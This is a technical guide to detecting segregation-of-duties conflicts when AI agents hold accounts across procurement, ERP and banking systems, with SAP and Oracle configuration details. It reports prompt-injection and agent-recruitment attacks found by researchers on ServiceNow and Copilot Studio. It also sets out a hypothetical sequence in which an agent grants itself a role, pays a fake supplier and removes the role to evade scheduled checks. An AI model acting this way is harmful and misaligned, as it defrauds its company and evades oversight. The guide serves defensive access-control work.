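1. On Monday, a company that exists only on paper emails a registration form. The agent creates the supplier in the procurement system.
2. Overnight, the procurement system copies the new record to the ERP system.
3. On Tuesday, the agent enters the supplier's invoice for $4,800.
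4. When the invoice is due, the ERP system adds it to a payment file and sends the file to the banking platform.
5. The agent releases the file, and the bank pays.

Unless the company has added an approval step, no person looks at the purchase. The conflict matrix for the chair purchase marks all three pairs of these duties as conflicts. To find them, an access-risk tool needs a rule for every combination of actions in each pair:

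| Conflicting duties | Systems | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain suppliers and enter invoices | Procurement and ERP | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Maintain suppliers and release payments | Procurement and bank | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Enter invoices and release payments | ERP and bank | 3 × 2 = 6 |

That makes 6 + 4 + 6 = 16 rules. Each one joins an action in one system to an action in another, so a ruleset written for a single system contains none of them. Copying all 16 into the ERP system's ruleset would not be enough, because a check of that system alone covers only PAYAGENT, which can't create suppliers or release payments.

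The first two conflicts depend partly on the overnight copy in step 2. If suppliers from the procurement system never reached the ERP system, the agent could register a fake supplier but could not get it paid. Whoever writes cross-system rules therefore has to know how data moves between the systems as well as who has which rights.

### The union of the accounts' rights

The example follows from a simple fact about sets. Let *E₁*, *E₂*, …, *Eₙ* be the sets of duties that the agent's accounts allow, and let *T* be a toxic combination, such as maintaining suppliers and releasing payments. A separate check of account *i* reports a conflict only if that account allows everything in *T*:

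*T* ⊆ *Eᵢ*

The agent can carry out the combination if its accounts allow everything in *T* between them:

*T* ⊆ *E₁* ∪ *E₂* ∪ … ∪ *Eₙ*

Each of the payables agent's three accounts allows only one duty, so no account allows a pair of duties. The union of their rights allows all three duties, and therefore all three pairs. Any toxic combination within one account's rights is also in the union, so a check of the union finds every conflict that the separate checks find, provided that it uses the same rules, and it may find more.

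The number of hidden conflicts can grow quickly with the number of accounts. An agent with five accounts, one for each duty in the chair purchase matrix, would pass five separate checks and still hold all seven conflicting pairs.

If the agent's connectors offer only a few fixed tools, the company can instead take the union of only the rights those tools use.

Static rules allow this problem because they refer to users. In its simplest form, according to *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016), a static rule names two roles that no user may have together. In the example, the company satisfies all three rules if it counts the agent's three accounts as three users, but breaks all three if it counts them as one, even though nobody's access has changed. The right count can't be determined mathematically, so the company has to tell its access-risk tool which accounts to treat as one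 user.

The same paper describes a stronger rule, from earlier work by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, that limits what a small group of users can do together. It would require at least three users to cover three duties. The agent's accounts would satisfy even this rule if the company counted each one as a separate user, because any two of them cover only two duties.

The problem remains if the company splits the job among three cooperating agents with one account each, because their combined rights are the same. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions of several agents in a company can combine across security domains.

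Rights to read data can also combine in harmful ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may infer sensitive information from several sources, even if the company has authorized it to use each one. For example, a purchasing agent might read a department's maximum budget in the ERP system and then negotiate by email with a supplier. If it reveals the budget, the supplier knows how much to ask for. The 16 rules would not catch this because they cover only creating, changing, entering and releasing. A company that wants to catch such leaks has to define them as separate risks.

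### What a tool needs to find the conflict

An access-risk tool can find the payables agent's conflicts only if four conditions hold:

1. The tool reads access data from every system where the agent has an account.
2. It knows that the accounts belong to the same agent.
3. It has rules that join actions in different systems.
4. Its data is current.

The same four conditions apply to employees with several accounts, and companies often fail to meet them there too. Agents make each condition harder to meet, partly because the tools identify users by details such as names and email addresses, which a service account may not have.

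### Reading every system

The company built an agent connector to each of the three systems because the agent couldn't work without them. An access-risk tool needs a separate GRC connector to each system to read who holds which rights there. The agent works without the GRC connectors, so a missing one causes no failure that would alert the company.

Leaving out one system can hide most of the conflicts. If the tool reads the procurement and ERP systems but not the banking platform, it can find only one of the three conflicts. It misses the two that involve releasing payments, including the one that joins supplier records directly to payments.

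SAP's delivered ruleset covers only SAP's financial and procurement systems, according to *Benefits and Challenges of Implementing Cross-System SoD Monitoring Using SAP GRC* (Pandya, 2022). SAP Access Control can also analyze other systems, but the company has to load those systems' access data and write the rules itself.

Companies can also send data from SAP Access Control to SAP Cloud Identity Access Governance and run the analysis there. SAP (2021) describes the jobs that copy the mitigating controls, objects and authorizations across. It warns that Access Control may not have all the authorization data for those objects, in which case an administrator has to collect it from the original systems first.

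This link can change which risks an approver sees. In SAP's support note *IAG Bridge*, a customer reports that a request for a role in S/4HANA normally shows only the risks in that system. After the customer switched on the cloud analysis, the same kind of request also showed the user's risks in other systems. The customer asked whether this was normal, which suggests that people can get used to seeing results from only one system.

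Oracle's Advanced Access Controls reads Oracle's cloud applications for ERP, supply chain, personnel and customer management by default. Companies can set up connections to several other Oracle products. For other vendors' software, such as Workday and Salesforce, they can import a spreadsheet in which each row lists one user and one of that user's roles.

According to Oracle's *Implementing Risk Management*, the spreadsheet accepts only roles as access points, so the tool can't detect the permissions inside them. Suppose API-2291 has a role named "Payments API" that only allows it to view payments. If the bank's administrator later adds the right to release them, the next spreadsheet will look exactly the same.

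Release 26A added user-defined connectors, which can show those permissions. They work with Oracle and non-Oracle applications that grant access through roles. Oracle's *Create Application Connectors for Deep SOD Analysis* specifies two flat files, which are plain tables of text:

| File | Columns | Example for the banking platform |
|---|---|---|
| Users and their security groups | User ID, user name, first name, last name, email, security group | API-2291 belongs to "Payments API" |
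| Security groups and their permissions | Security group, group type, permission, permission type, security policy | "Payments API" allows "Release payment batch" |

The tool joins the files on the security group's name. Joining the two example rows shows that API-2291 can release a batch of payments. If the names differ, as with "Payments API" in one file and "Payment API" in the other, the tool can't connect the account to its permissions.

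To set this up, an administrator creates a storage area in Oracle's cloud and a link for uploading files to it, uploads both files, and registers them as a new data source. The administrator then runs one job to read the access data and another to match the users. After that, the company can build models that combine this data with data from Oracle's own applications.

Neither file has a column that marks an account as an AI agent or names the other accounts the agent uses, so the connector can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

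### Knowing which accounts belong together

Even with all three systems connected, the tool lists SVC-PROC-07, PAYAGENT and API-2291, and nothing in these names shows that they belong to the same agent.

In SAP Access Control, an administrator can use master user ID mapping to choose one of a person's IDs as the master and link the others to it. An analysis of any linked ID then covers the access of all of them. For the payables agent, PAYAGENT could be the master, with the other two IDs linked to it. The administrator can enter links one at a time or upload them in bulk, but bulk uploads need checking. SAP's *Mass Upload option in "Maintain Master User ID Mapping" is not working*, a support note for release 12.0, covers a case in which the upload saved incorrect entries.

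Several IDs can share one master, but no ID can have more than one. That works for people, who should not share accounts, but not for a service account that two agents use. If the payables agent and a treasury agent both release payments through API-2291, the administrator can link that ID to only one of them, so the other agent's rights look smaller than they are.

Oracle uses "global users" for the same purpose. An administrator selects one or more identifying details, and a job groups the accounts whose details match. Oracle's *Configure Global Users* lists email address, first name, last name and user name as the choices, with email as the default. If the administrator selects more than one, all of them must match, so adding details can only split a person's accounts into more groups.

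Service accounts often lack these details. In Oracle, names and email addresses usually come from a user's person record. According to Oracle's *Global Users*, if an account has no person record, all three values appear as "unknown" followed by the user name. PAYAGENT would appear as "unknown PAYAGENT", which is unlikely to match anything in the other two systems.

For example, a company might use Oracle's ERP system with the default matching setting. Hana, who has her own account for creating suppliers in the procurement system, might set up the agent's login on the banking platform and register it with her own email address.

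| Agent's account | Email on record | Likely match |
|---|---|---|
| SVC-PROC-07 | The purchasing team's shared mailbox | Any other account with that address |
| PAYAGENT | None | No other account |
| API-2291 | Hana's address | Hana |

The tool now finds a conflict but reports it under Hana's name, because it records her as able to create suppliers with her own account and release payments with API-2291. An investigator might decide that Hana doesn't need the right to create suppliers and remove it. The next run would close the incident, even though the agent could still register suppliers, enter their invoices and pay them.

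The report about Hana may be right, since she does have both rights if she knows the password for API-2291. But the company needs to treat this as a separate problem from the agent's own access.

Matching can also group too many accounts. If the purchasing team registers 12 programs under its shared mailbox address, the tool may treat them as one user with a long list of conflicts that no single program has. An administrator who sees that list may well leave service accounts out of the analysis.

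When an administrator saves a new selection of matching details, Oracle deletes all existing global users, along with the results of access models and the incidents from controls. The company then has to match everyone again and rerun its models and controls. For a few agents, it is usually simpler to correct the details on each agent's accounts so that they match each other and nobody else's.

Oracle's list of global users provides a quick check afterwards, because it shows how many data sources each user has accounts in. The number should be three for the payables agent. If it is one, the tool has not joined the agent's accounts, and a report with no conflicts is weak evidence that none exist.

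A survey suggests that many companies would find this matching difficult. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 43% of organizations said they used shared service accounts for AI agents, and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36% gave an agent its own identity and 12% were unsure what their agents used. The answers overlap because one organization can use several methods.

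The survey received 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* discloses that Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey's percentages may not hold for companies in general, but the methods they describe cause the matching problems in the example. An agent that borrows Hana's login in one system and Ivan's in another has no account of its own in either, so linking its access across the two systems would also merge the two employees' identities.

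### Rules that join the systems

A tool that reads every system and matches the accounts still needs the 16 rules. In SAP Access Control, an administrator has to set these up deliberately. Mastering SAP's *How to Detect BPC Risk in SAP Access Control*, a guide to release 10, covers most of the steps:

1. Create a connector group and set its type to "Cross System Group".
2. Add the GRC connectors of the systems to the group.
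3. Create custom functions for the duties and set their analysis scope to "Cross System".
4. List the actions and permissions for each duty in every system where someone can perform it.
5. Create a risk that combines the functions, and generate its rules.
6. Test the risk with a role in one system and a conflicting role in another.

The type of group in step 1 is easy to get wrong because the groups that come with SAP's standard ruleset are "logical groups". A logical group applies the same rules to several systems, one system at a time. If it contains the procurement and ERP systems, the tool checks each one separately for conflicts. The tool also checks for conflicts between access rights in one system and access rights in the other only if the group is a cross-system group.

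SAP's cloud product makes the same distinction between its groups. Cross-system rules may also be missing after a company uploads its ruleset. SAP has a support note about a customer whose cross-system risks went undetected after such an upload. The error message was that the product does not support uploading rules for a cross-system group.

The scope setting in step 3 confuses administrators too. B G (2012) asked on SAP's community forum why a company shouldn't simply select "Cross System" for every function. One answer was that the setting does nothing without the right connector group. Another reason is the number of rules, which an answer to Jes (2008) on the same forum illustrates. Two functions each contain one action, and both actions exist in two systems. The tool then generates four rules:

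| | Action 2 in system A | Action 2 in system B |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1 in system A** | Within A | Across A and B |
| **Action 1 in system B** | Across A and B | Within B |

Checking each system separately would need only two of these rules. More generally, if two functions have *a* and *b* actions in each of *s* systems, separate checks need *s* × *a* × *b* rules, while a cross-system check needs (*s* × *a*) × (*s* × *b*) = *s²* × *a* × *b*. With ten systems, the cross-system check needs ten times as many rules.

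The payables example needs few rules because each duty exists in only one system. If the ERP system also offered two ways to change suppliers, the supplier function would contain four actions instead of two. The three risks would then need 4 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 26 rules.

Mastering SAP's guide reports that rule generation can go from 30 minutes to over 30 hours if a company defines too many risks as cross-system. It advises companies to be selective about which functions and systems they include. This is sensible for employees, because their jobs show which systems they use together. But a company that chose its cross-system rules before it had agents may have left out a pair of systems because no employee used both, and an agent may now connect them.

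The guide's own example raises another problem. It concerns SAP Business Planning and Consolidation (BPC), which companies use to prepare financial statements. The risk is that someone can both change the structure of the accounts in the ERP system and post adjustments in BPC. In the release the guide covers, the tool could test a permission only if it belonged to an action, and the BPC permission had no suitable action. The guide's workaround is to create an empty transaction, Z_BPC, and attach the permission to it.

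The tool then flags a BPC user only if the user has both the permission and the empty transaction Z_BPC. The company therefore has to give everyone Z_BPC through a common role and check before every review that nobody lacks it. An administrator setting up an agent's account has no obvious reason to add a transaction that does nothing. If the administrator leaves it out, the agent could post adjustments in BPC without appearing in the report.

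In Oracle's tool, a model that joins several systems needs access data from each one. The page for creating models offers data from one source by default, initially Oracle's own cloud applications. The administrator has to select the banking platform's data as well, or the model will test only access in Oracle's applications. Christie describes libraries of ready-made models for Oracle's applications and for each Oracle product that a company connects. A company probably has to build its own model to join supplier records to an outside bank's platform.

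### Data from different days

A cross-system report is only as current as its oldest source. Suppose the company runs one on March 10, using ERP data from that morning, procurement data from Sunday, and a file from the banking platform dated February 28. The report will not include the right to release payments that the bank's administrator gave API-2291 on March 3.

The tool finds the agent's conflict between supplier records and invoices. It misses the two conflicts that involve payments because its copy of the data shows API-2291 with view-only access to payments. The report is dated March 10, but its bank data was already ten days old by then.

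Oracle recommends synchronizing its connected products once a day and shows when each source last synchronized successfully. With a user-defined connector, that date may be misleading because the job reads whatever files are in storage. It could succeed every morning with a bank file that nobody has replaced since February. The file's age is a better guide to how current the data is.

Oracle's spreadsheet import carries a different risk, because each import replaces all the previous import's data. If someone prepares the March spreadsheet from a list of employees, API-2291 disappears from the analysis, along with any conflict that depends on it. An administrator who compares the number of accounts before and after an import would notice the loss.

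Account expiry dates can also hide a conflict temporarily. SAP's support note *Risk Analysis against Cross System and physical system for expired users* describes an analysis that reported no cross-system risks for a user whose account had expired in one of the systems. Leaving out an expired account is reasonable while nobody can use it. But if PAYAGENT expires on Friday and an administrator extends it on Monday, a weekend analysis could miss cross-system conflicts that return when the account is extended.

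### How a development bank joined its systems

Meeting the four conditions can take a lot of work, even without agents. Pandya, a consultant who specializes in SAP's access-risk tools, describes a project at a development bank with operations in several countries. The bank wanted to know which employees had conflicting rights across its SAP systems and four others, which handled treasury, loan funds, currency, and payments through SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions.

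The bank had been comparing users' access by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes. It decided outside software would cost too much and instead extended its SAP tool, which took about ten months.

The team first had to write a ruleset for the other systems. They listed every permission in each system, grouped the permissions into functions such as creating a vendor or processing a payment, and then worked out which functions conflicted. The functions contained no actions, only permissions, so the team didn't need an empty transaction like the one in the BPC example.

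The team could not import the access data from the non-SAP systems automatically, so it prepared 11 files by hand and wrote a program to load them. It had to find and correct mistakes in some of the files. It also had to ask SAP for help because the documentation left out a required setting for the non-SAP systems.

Some user IDs in the non-SAP systems also did not follow the bank's standard for unique IDs or match its central directory of users. SAP's tool did not recognize them, so the load failed. The team corrected the IDs in the file and loaded it again.

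The analysis showed the bank which users had conflicting access, so its risk managers could monitor them. Business managers then chose mitigating controls for risks such as fraudulent cash transfers. Pandya doesn't say how many conflicts the project found, so it is hard to judge whether the results justified ten months of work. But the project shows that a company can extend SAP's tool to quite different systems if it writes the rules and prepares the data.

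The project concerned people, and matching would be harder for an agent with several service accounts. When an employee's ID was wrong, the team could find the right one by looking up the person in the central directory. SVC-PROC-07 and API-2291 do not belong to employees, and the link between them may exist only in the agent's connector settings, which the bank's data did not include. The team would have needed a separate list of each agent's accounts, and someone to keep it up to date.

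The error might also be harder to notice. The bank's mismatched IDs stopped the load, so the team had to deal with them. A service account could have a valid ID in each system and load without error as three separate users with one duty each. The analysis would then report no conflicts.

Pandya says that the bank could justify putting a large effort into the ruleset because building one is not a recurring task. This assumption is fair for systems whose functions rarely change, and the bank already had a process for making changes. It is less safe for agents, since a new tool or connector can let an agent perform a duty through a route missing from the original list of permissions.

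## How an agent's rights grow after it has been approved

An employee's access normally grows when someone requests a role for them, and the company can check that request against its ruleset. An agent can gain access without such a request when someone gives it a new tool or lets it pass work to another agent. An agent that manages user accounts can also grant new rights itself.

### A new tool on an old agent

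In Oracle's AI Agent Studio, builders decide which tools an agent has. When someone runs the agent, Oracle Fusion checks the rights of that person, or of the service account used for the run. Oracle recommends keeping builder privileges, run access and service accounts separate, so that nobody gets more control than their job requires.

To change an existing agent, a builder opens its agent team (the unit that users run, containing one or more agents), changes the team's tools, tests it if necessary, and publishes it, according to Oracle's manual *How do I use AI Agent Studio?* (Mathew, 2025). The procedure includes no access request or check for conflicts.

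A new tool lets an agent do only what the tool's account permits. Suppose a company approves an agent in January to answer suppliers' questions. The agent runs overnight under a Fusion service account that can also change supplier records, because an administrator copied the account's role from an older purchasing program.

| Month | Tool the builder adds | Account the tool uses | What the agent can now do | Conflicts in Fusion's check |
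|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Look up suppliers and invoices | Fusion service account | Answer questions | 0 |
| March | Change supplier records | The same account | Also change bank details | 0 |
| May | Release payments on the bank's platform | API-2291, which another program already uses | Also pay the suppliers it has changed | 0 |

The March tool works immediately because the service account already had the right it needs. Without that right, Fusion would have rejected the call, and someone would have had to request more access. That request could have been checked against a ruleset. The May tool uses its own login, so the service account's rights don't limit it, and Fusion's check can't detect a conflict that lies partly in the bank's system. Removing the service account's unused rights in January would have blocked the March tool but not the May tool.

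### What a builder can change

Oracle assigns builder roles by product area, such as procurement or financials, and a company can give one person the roles for every area. Within each area, the company can control whether a builder may read, update or delete certain types of resource. According to Oracle, these privileges apply to a whole type, not to individual tools. If the tool that looks up suppliers and the one that changes supplier records are both business object tools in procurement, the company can't use these privileges to let Hana update the first but not the second.

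For an external REST tool, the agent's builder enters each operation separately, with its address and whether it reads or changes data. For an MCP tool, Mathew lists the server's address, the connection method and the type of login, but doesn't mention selecting individual operations. If the server's owner later adds an operation for releasing payments, the agent may be able to use it even though nobody has edited the agent.

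The privilege that Oracle requires for creating external REST tools may not prevent this either, because the manual lists extra privileges for REST tools, chat channels and schedules, but none for MCP tools.

Builders also choose which roles may run an agent team and whether a person must approve a REST tool's action before it happens, so building and running agents are less separate than they sound. In a set-up guide, Oracle adds the right to run agents to the builder's role for convenience, though it mentions a separate role as an alternative.

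The right to run agents does little harm by itself, because Fusion still checks what the runner can do. Combining a builder role with a duty in the purchase process is more serious. Suppose Hana can create suppliers and also edit the agent that summarizes invoices for Ivan. She could register a fictitious supplier, Norwell Consulting, and then instruct the agent to describe it as trusted. She can't approve the payment, but she can influence what Ivan reads before he approves it. Builder roles are ordinary Fusion roles, so a company should be able to write an access model that flags users who have both a builder role and supplier maintenance rights.

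### Two clean agents and their supervisor

An agent can also use a right it doesn't hold by passing the task to an agent that holds it. In Oracle's supervisor teams, for example, the supervisor divides a request among its worker agents and needs no business tools of its own.

Suppose a company has one worker agent that maintains supplier records and another that approves payments. The company checks both and finds no conflict between their access rights. A builder then adds a supervisor agent that directs them.

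| Agent | Its own rights | Agents it can instruct | Rights it can reach | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier worker | Maintain suppliers | None | Maintain suppliers | No |
| Payment worker | Approve payments | None | Approve payments | No |
| Supervisor | None | Both workers | Maintain suppliers and approve payments | Yes |

A forged letter that deceives the supervisor can now lead to both a false supplier record and a payment. A review of accounts could easily miss the supervisor, because it has no access rights for a reviewer to check.

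To find the conflict, the company has to test the rights an agent can *reach*: its own, plus those of every agent it can instruct. If *E*(*a*) is the set of agent *a*'s own rights, and *b₁*, *b₂*, …, *bₖ* are the agents it can instruct, then:

*Reach*(*a*) = *E*(*a*) ∪ *E*(*b₁*) ∪ *E*(*b₂*) ∪ … ∪ *E*(*bₖ*)

The list of *b*'s has to include agents further down the chain. If an email agent can pass work to the supervisor, it also gains access to both workers' rights, even though it never contacts the workers directly.

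Reach is only an upper limit, because a worker may accept only narrow requests or a person may have to approve its actions. As with a single assistant, the user's own rights also limit the team if every tool passes on the user's identity. The conflict remains for users who hold conflicting rights themselves, as Ben does, and for workers whose tools sign in with their own accounts.

A worker agent's rights should count as its supervisor's, even though rulesets don't credit a human manager with everything their staff can do. The Amazon fraud shows that those rulesets can miss a manager who works through subordinates. A human subordinate can at least question or report a strange request. Oracle's worker agents are a weaker safeguard because, as Mathew describes them, they perform narrow tasks and don't make high-level decisions. The supervisor decides when to call a worker and what context to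 give it, so the payment worker may never learn that the supplier is only a day old.

### How teams acquire new members

A supervisor agent can do more each time someone adds a worker agent to its team. Oracle's *Create Custom AI Agents of Type Supervisor* describes how builders can create new workers or add existing agents. Permission to run the team is granted by role and covers the whole team. If a builder adds the payment worker to a team that the whole purchasing department can run, everyone in the department can send it requests. If the worker's tool uses the requester's rights, Fusion should still refuse any payment the requester isn't allowed to make.

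Where a builder creates an agent determines whether other teams can use it. Oracle's *Can I use any agent in my agent team or workflow?* explains that agents from the studio's general Agents tab are reusable, while an agent created inside a team stays there. A company can therefore keep its payment worker out of other teams by creating it inside one. But if three teams share a supplier worker and a builder gives it a tool for posting invoices, all three supervisors can then post invoices through it.

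Oracle now encourages customers to build new teams as workflows, which show the order of steps and the agents involved as a graph, making it easier to list which agents can instruct which others. Workflows don't remove the conflict, because they can still contain a supervisor that chooses among workers. Oracle's tool for converting an existing supervisor team into a workflow also carries over the team's workers and tools, along with any conflict between them.

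With Oracle's App Builder, a user describes an application in ordinary words, and the software selects suitable agents from those that already exist. Oracle presents this as a convenience, giving the example of an executive who asks for one workspace covering sales, production and staffing. For some requests, one agent's output becomes another's input. The resulting application stays within each user's permissions, but the user may not know which agents have been combined and is unlikely to ask whether the combination breaks segregation of duties.

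### Agents that can find one another by default

In the Oracle examples, someone asks for a team of agents, but some products have let agents call on one another without anyone specifically deciding to connect them.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. AppOmni, a security company, found that the default settings grouped ServiceNow's agents into teams and let them discover each other. In its tests, text planted by a user with few rights could mislead an agent working for a user with more rights. That agent could then use more powerful agents to read restricted records or change data. The attacks worked even with ServiceNow's protection against planted instructions switched on.

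CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow called agents' ability to recruit one another an intentional design choice and clarified the options in its documentation. The patch in the headline fixed a separate flaw, so a customer that only installed the patch could still have agents that do this.

The Connected Agents feature in Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets builders reuse an existing agent instead of repeating its setup. If one agent already sends official emails, for example, another can call it. Zenity Labs, a security research group, says the feature opens selected parts of an agent, such as its tools, to all other agents in the same environment. eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* reports that the feature is on by default for new agents, and that Copilot Studio has no built-in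 way to see which agents have connected to a given one. In Zenity's demonstration, a malicious agent connected to a trusted agent and used it.

Both were researchers' tests and don't measure how often companies lose money this way, but they show that a list of planned teams can understate what an agent can reach. If a company can't find out which agents have connected, the safe assumption is that any agent in the environment can use whatever the others share.

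### An agent that manages user accounts

SAP's online store for ready-made automation offers a template called the Security Assistant Agent, built by the consulting firm Infosys. It works through Joule. According to Infosys' *Security Assistant Agent Configuration & User Guide* (2026), it can create users in S/4HANA, assign and remove their roles, reset passwords, lock and unlock accounts, and extend their validity. An administrator types a sentence naming a role and a user, and the agent replies that it has assigned the role.

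Access administration conflicts with any payment duty because whoever controls access can obtain the missing half of a toxic combination. Suppose an agent can approve payments and assign roles, but can't maintain suppliers. A rule that pairs suppliers with payments doesn't flag it. The agent could still do the following after a forged or careless instruction:

1. It assigns the supplier role to its own account.
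2. It registers Norwell Consulting.
3. It approves Norwell's invoice for $4,800.
4. It removes the supplier role again.

The agent holds all the conflicting rights only between steps 1 and 4. If the company analyzes its users every Sunday and the agent completes these steps on a Tuesday, the report won't show the conflict. The agent could also create a second account and give it the supplier role, so that neither account ever holds both rights.

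An agent that places orders and administers access could give itself the right to record goods receipts. If it enters invoices instead, it could give itself the right to approve payments. In the conflict matrix for the chair purchase, access administration would be a sixth duty that conflicts with all the other five, raising the number of marked pairs from 7 to 12. It also belongs on the list of critical rights, because an agent with no purchasing duties could use it to create one account that maintains suppliers and another that approves payments.

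### What the guide requires before a role changes

The Infosys guide describes no step in which a manager or the role's owner approves an individual role change, and no test of the change against a ruleset. It does require the company to give users the right roles for SAP Build and Joule before they can use the agent. The template runs without modification, and the guide lists "extending security validation logic" as an optional change. Infosys promises "governed and auditable execution" of security tasks, but a company that wants an approval step would have to build it.

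The guide connects the agent to S/4HANA through basic authentication, which normally means a stored user name and password, so the agent probably works through a shared account. The agent mainly saves time for a security administrator who could assign the role anyway, but it could open all of user administration to anyone else who gets access to it. The guide also explains how to switch the agent on in other places, such as S/4HANA itself, which could give more people access to it.

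An SAP ruleset may not recognize what the agent's account can do. The agent calls a web service named ZVP_PC_K_ABAP_DUMP_SRV, which the standard ruleset is unlikely to include because SAP reserves names beginning with Z for customers' and partners' own additions. Someone who maps services to functions by name could easily file it under technical support, since an ABAP dump is an error report from a crashed program. Risk Terminator may also miss a role assignment made by the agent, because it reacts to an administrator's use of particular transactions and the agent uses none of them. A company can test this by asking the agent to assign a conflicting role to a test user.

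Microsoft is stricter in Dynamics 365, where it blocks agents from the forms for assigning roles. SAP customers can get some of the same protection by preventing purchasing and payment agents from instructing the Security Assistant. Otherwise, these agents can assign roles through the Security Assistant and so gain any role its account can grant.

People who administer agents can also gain too much power. Microsoft Entra's Agent ID Administrator role is for managing agents' identities. The security company Silverfort found that people with this role could also take over the identities of programs that were not agents, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026). They could then gain any broad rights those programs had. SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges* reports that Microsoft released a fix on April 9. Until then,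 a reviewer who judged the role by its name would have put it in the wrong risk category.

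## Checking an agent's combined rights before access is granted

An access request normally covers one account in one system. To prevent a toxic combination of rights, the company has to check the request against everything the agent can already do, including through its other accounts and through other agents.

### The procedure

1. List the agent's accounts and tools, including those in the request.
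2. Translate each one into duties, such as entering invoices, by finding out what the tool calls and what the account behind it may do.
3. Add the duties of every agent it can instruct, and of any agents further down the chain.
4. Take the union of all these duties.
5. Test the union against one ruleset that covers every system involved.
6. Refuse the request, split it, or accept it with a mitigating control. If the request changes, repeat steps 1 to 5 before granting it.

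In step 2, the company should count all of an account's rights, including any that the agent's current tools don't use. If a tool runs with the signed-in user's rights, the company should instead list what the agent may do for any user.

Oracle suggests giving each agent a "job contract" that sets out its intended and prohibited outcomes, the tools and data it may use, and the points where a person must check its work. The contract is a good starting point for step 1, but the list of tools should come from the agent's current settings, because a builder may have added tools without updating the contract.

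### An invoice agent that asks for supplier maintenance

Suppose an agent reads invoices from a mailbox and enters them in the ERP system. When an invoice shows a new address for a supplier, the agent stops and Hana corrects the supplier record. Ivan, who manages accounts payable, wants to avoid these delays, so he requests a connector to the procurement system that would let the agent make the corrections itself.

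Steps 1 to 3 produce this list:

| Tool | Account or agent behind it | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Mailbox login | None in the conflict matrix |
| Post an invoice | INVAGENT in the ERP system | Enter invoices |
| Ask about a payment | The payment agent | Approve payments |
| Maintain suppliers (requested) | SVC-PROC-12 in the procurement system | Maintain supplier records |

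The third tool lets the invoice agent send requests to the payment agent. A builder added it so that the invoice agent could tell suppliers whether the company had paid them. But the payment agent also approves payments and accepts any request from the invoice agent, so payment approval counts among the invoice agent's combined rights.

In step 4, the union contains three duties: entering invoices, approving payments and maintaining supplier records. Step 5 shows that all three pairs of duties conflict. The conflict between entering invoices and approving payments existed before Ivan's request, and the connector would add the other two. The company should therefore review all three.

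For step 6, the company can compare several versions of the agent:

| Version | Duties within reach | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent today | Enter invoices, approve payments | 1 |
| With the connector as requested | Enter invoices, approve payments, maintain supplier records | 3 |
| With the connector, but no link to the payment agent | Enter invoices, maintain supplier records | 1 |
| With a tool for addresses only, and no link to the payment agent | Enter invoices, change supplier addresses | 0 |

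The last version gives Ivan what he needs. The SVC-PROC-12 account should also get a narrower role, because otherwise it could still change bank details through another tool. The agent can look up payments with a read-only tool instead of asking the payment agent.

The zero in that row applies only where changing an address is harmless. An address change can cause harm if a company mails checks to suppliers or confirms new bank details by writing to the address on file, so such a company should treat address changes as part of supplier maintenance.

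The company could also refuse the request and leave the corrections to Hana, or give them to a separate agent that the invoice agent can't instruct. If it accepts the connector as requested, it needs a mitigating control for each of the three conflicts. For example, before the next payment goes out, Hana could call every supplier whose bank details the agent has changed, using the phone number from the old record. Ivan shouldn't approve the exception, since he made the request.

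### Oracle's rules for pairs of roles

Oracle's provisioning rules automate a small part of step 5. Each rule lists two conflicting Fusion roles and a risk level of high, medium or low. An administrator can write rules by hand or run a job that generates them from the company's active access controls. Christie explains that one control can produce many rules because several roles may lead to the same access points.

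The company can use the rules in two places. A page in Oracle's Security Console, which must first be switched on, tests a role while an administrator is building it. A web service tests a user when the company's own request software sends it a user name and the codes of the requested roles. The service returns either the codes of the conflicting roles or "No Violations".

The two tests can give different answers. The Security Console searches all the roles contained in the new role, while the web service checks only roles that the user holds directly or has requested. Suppose a company has written one rule by hand, under which Payee Bank Account Management conflicts with Payables Payment Creation. An agent's account already has the role Supplier Manager, which contains Payee Bank Account Management, and someone requests Accounts Payable Payment Supervisor for the account, which contains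 Payables Payment Creation. The web service returns "No Violations" because the account neither directly holds nor has requested either role in the rule. If the request is granted, the agent could change a supplier's bank account and create the payment.

Generating the rules automatically should reduce this problem, since the job can also pair the larger roles that people actually request. Oracle's undated data sheet, *Advanced Access Controls Cloud Service*, describes the weakness of testing roles by name, warning that companies that test only broad roles quickly lose track of the privileges inside them.

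Provisioning rules also cover only Oracle Cloud roles. If the company's ERP system were Oracle's, the rules could test a new role for INVAGENT, but not the invoice agent's account in another vendor's procurement system or its link to the payment agent.

### Access Guardrails

Oracle Access Governance manages access requests for Oracle's and other vendors' systems. Users request access bundles, which are packages of permissions, and an administrator can attach an Access Guardrail to a bundle. According to Oracle, a guardrail can require an identity to have or lack a certain permission, or to match an attribute such as a department.

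Oracle's *Compliance Checks using Access Guardrails in Access Governance* gives the example of a company that attaches a guardrail to its accounts receivable bundle. The guardrail requires that the user not have the accounts payable permission. When someone from accounts payable requests the bundle, the guardrail reports a violation.

This guardrail works in only one direction. If someone with the receivables permission later requests payables, they are requesting a different bundle, so the company needs a second guardrail on that bundle. To keep the invoice agent's three duties apart regardless of request order, the company needs a guardrail with two conditions on each of the three bundles.

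The administrator also has to choose how the conditions combine. With "All", the identity must meet every condition, while with "Any" it has to meet only one. Suppose the supplier bundle has a guardrail with two conditions: the identity cannot enter invoices, and it cannot approve payments. INVAGENT can enter invoices but not approve payments. With "Any", it would pass because it meets the payment condition, so the company needs "All". An administrator can test the guardrail on a chosen identity before relying on it.

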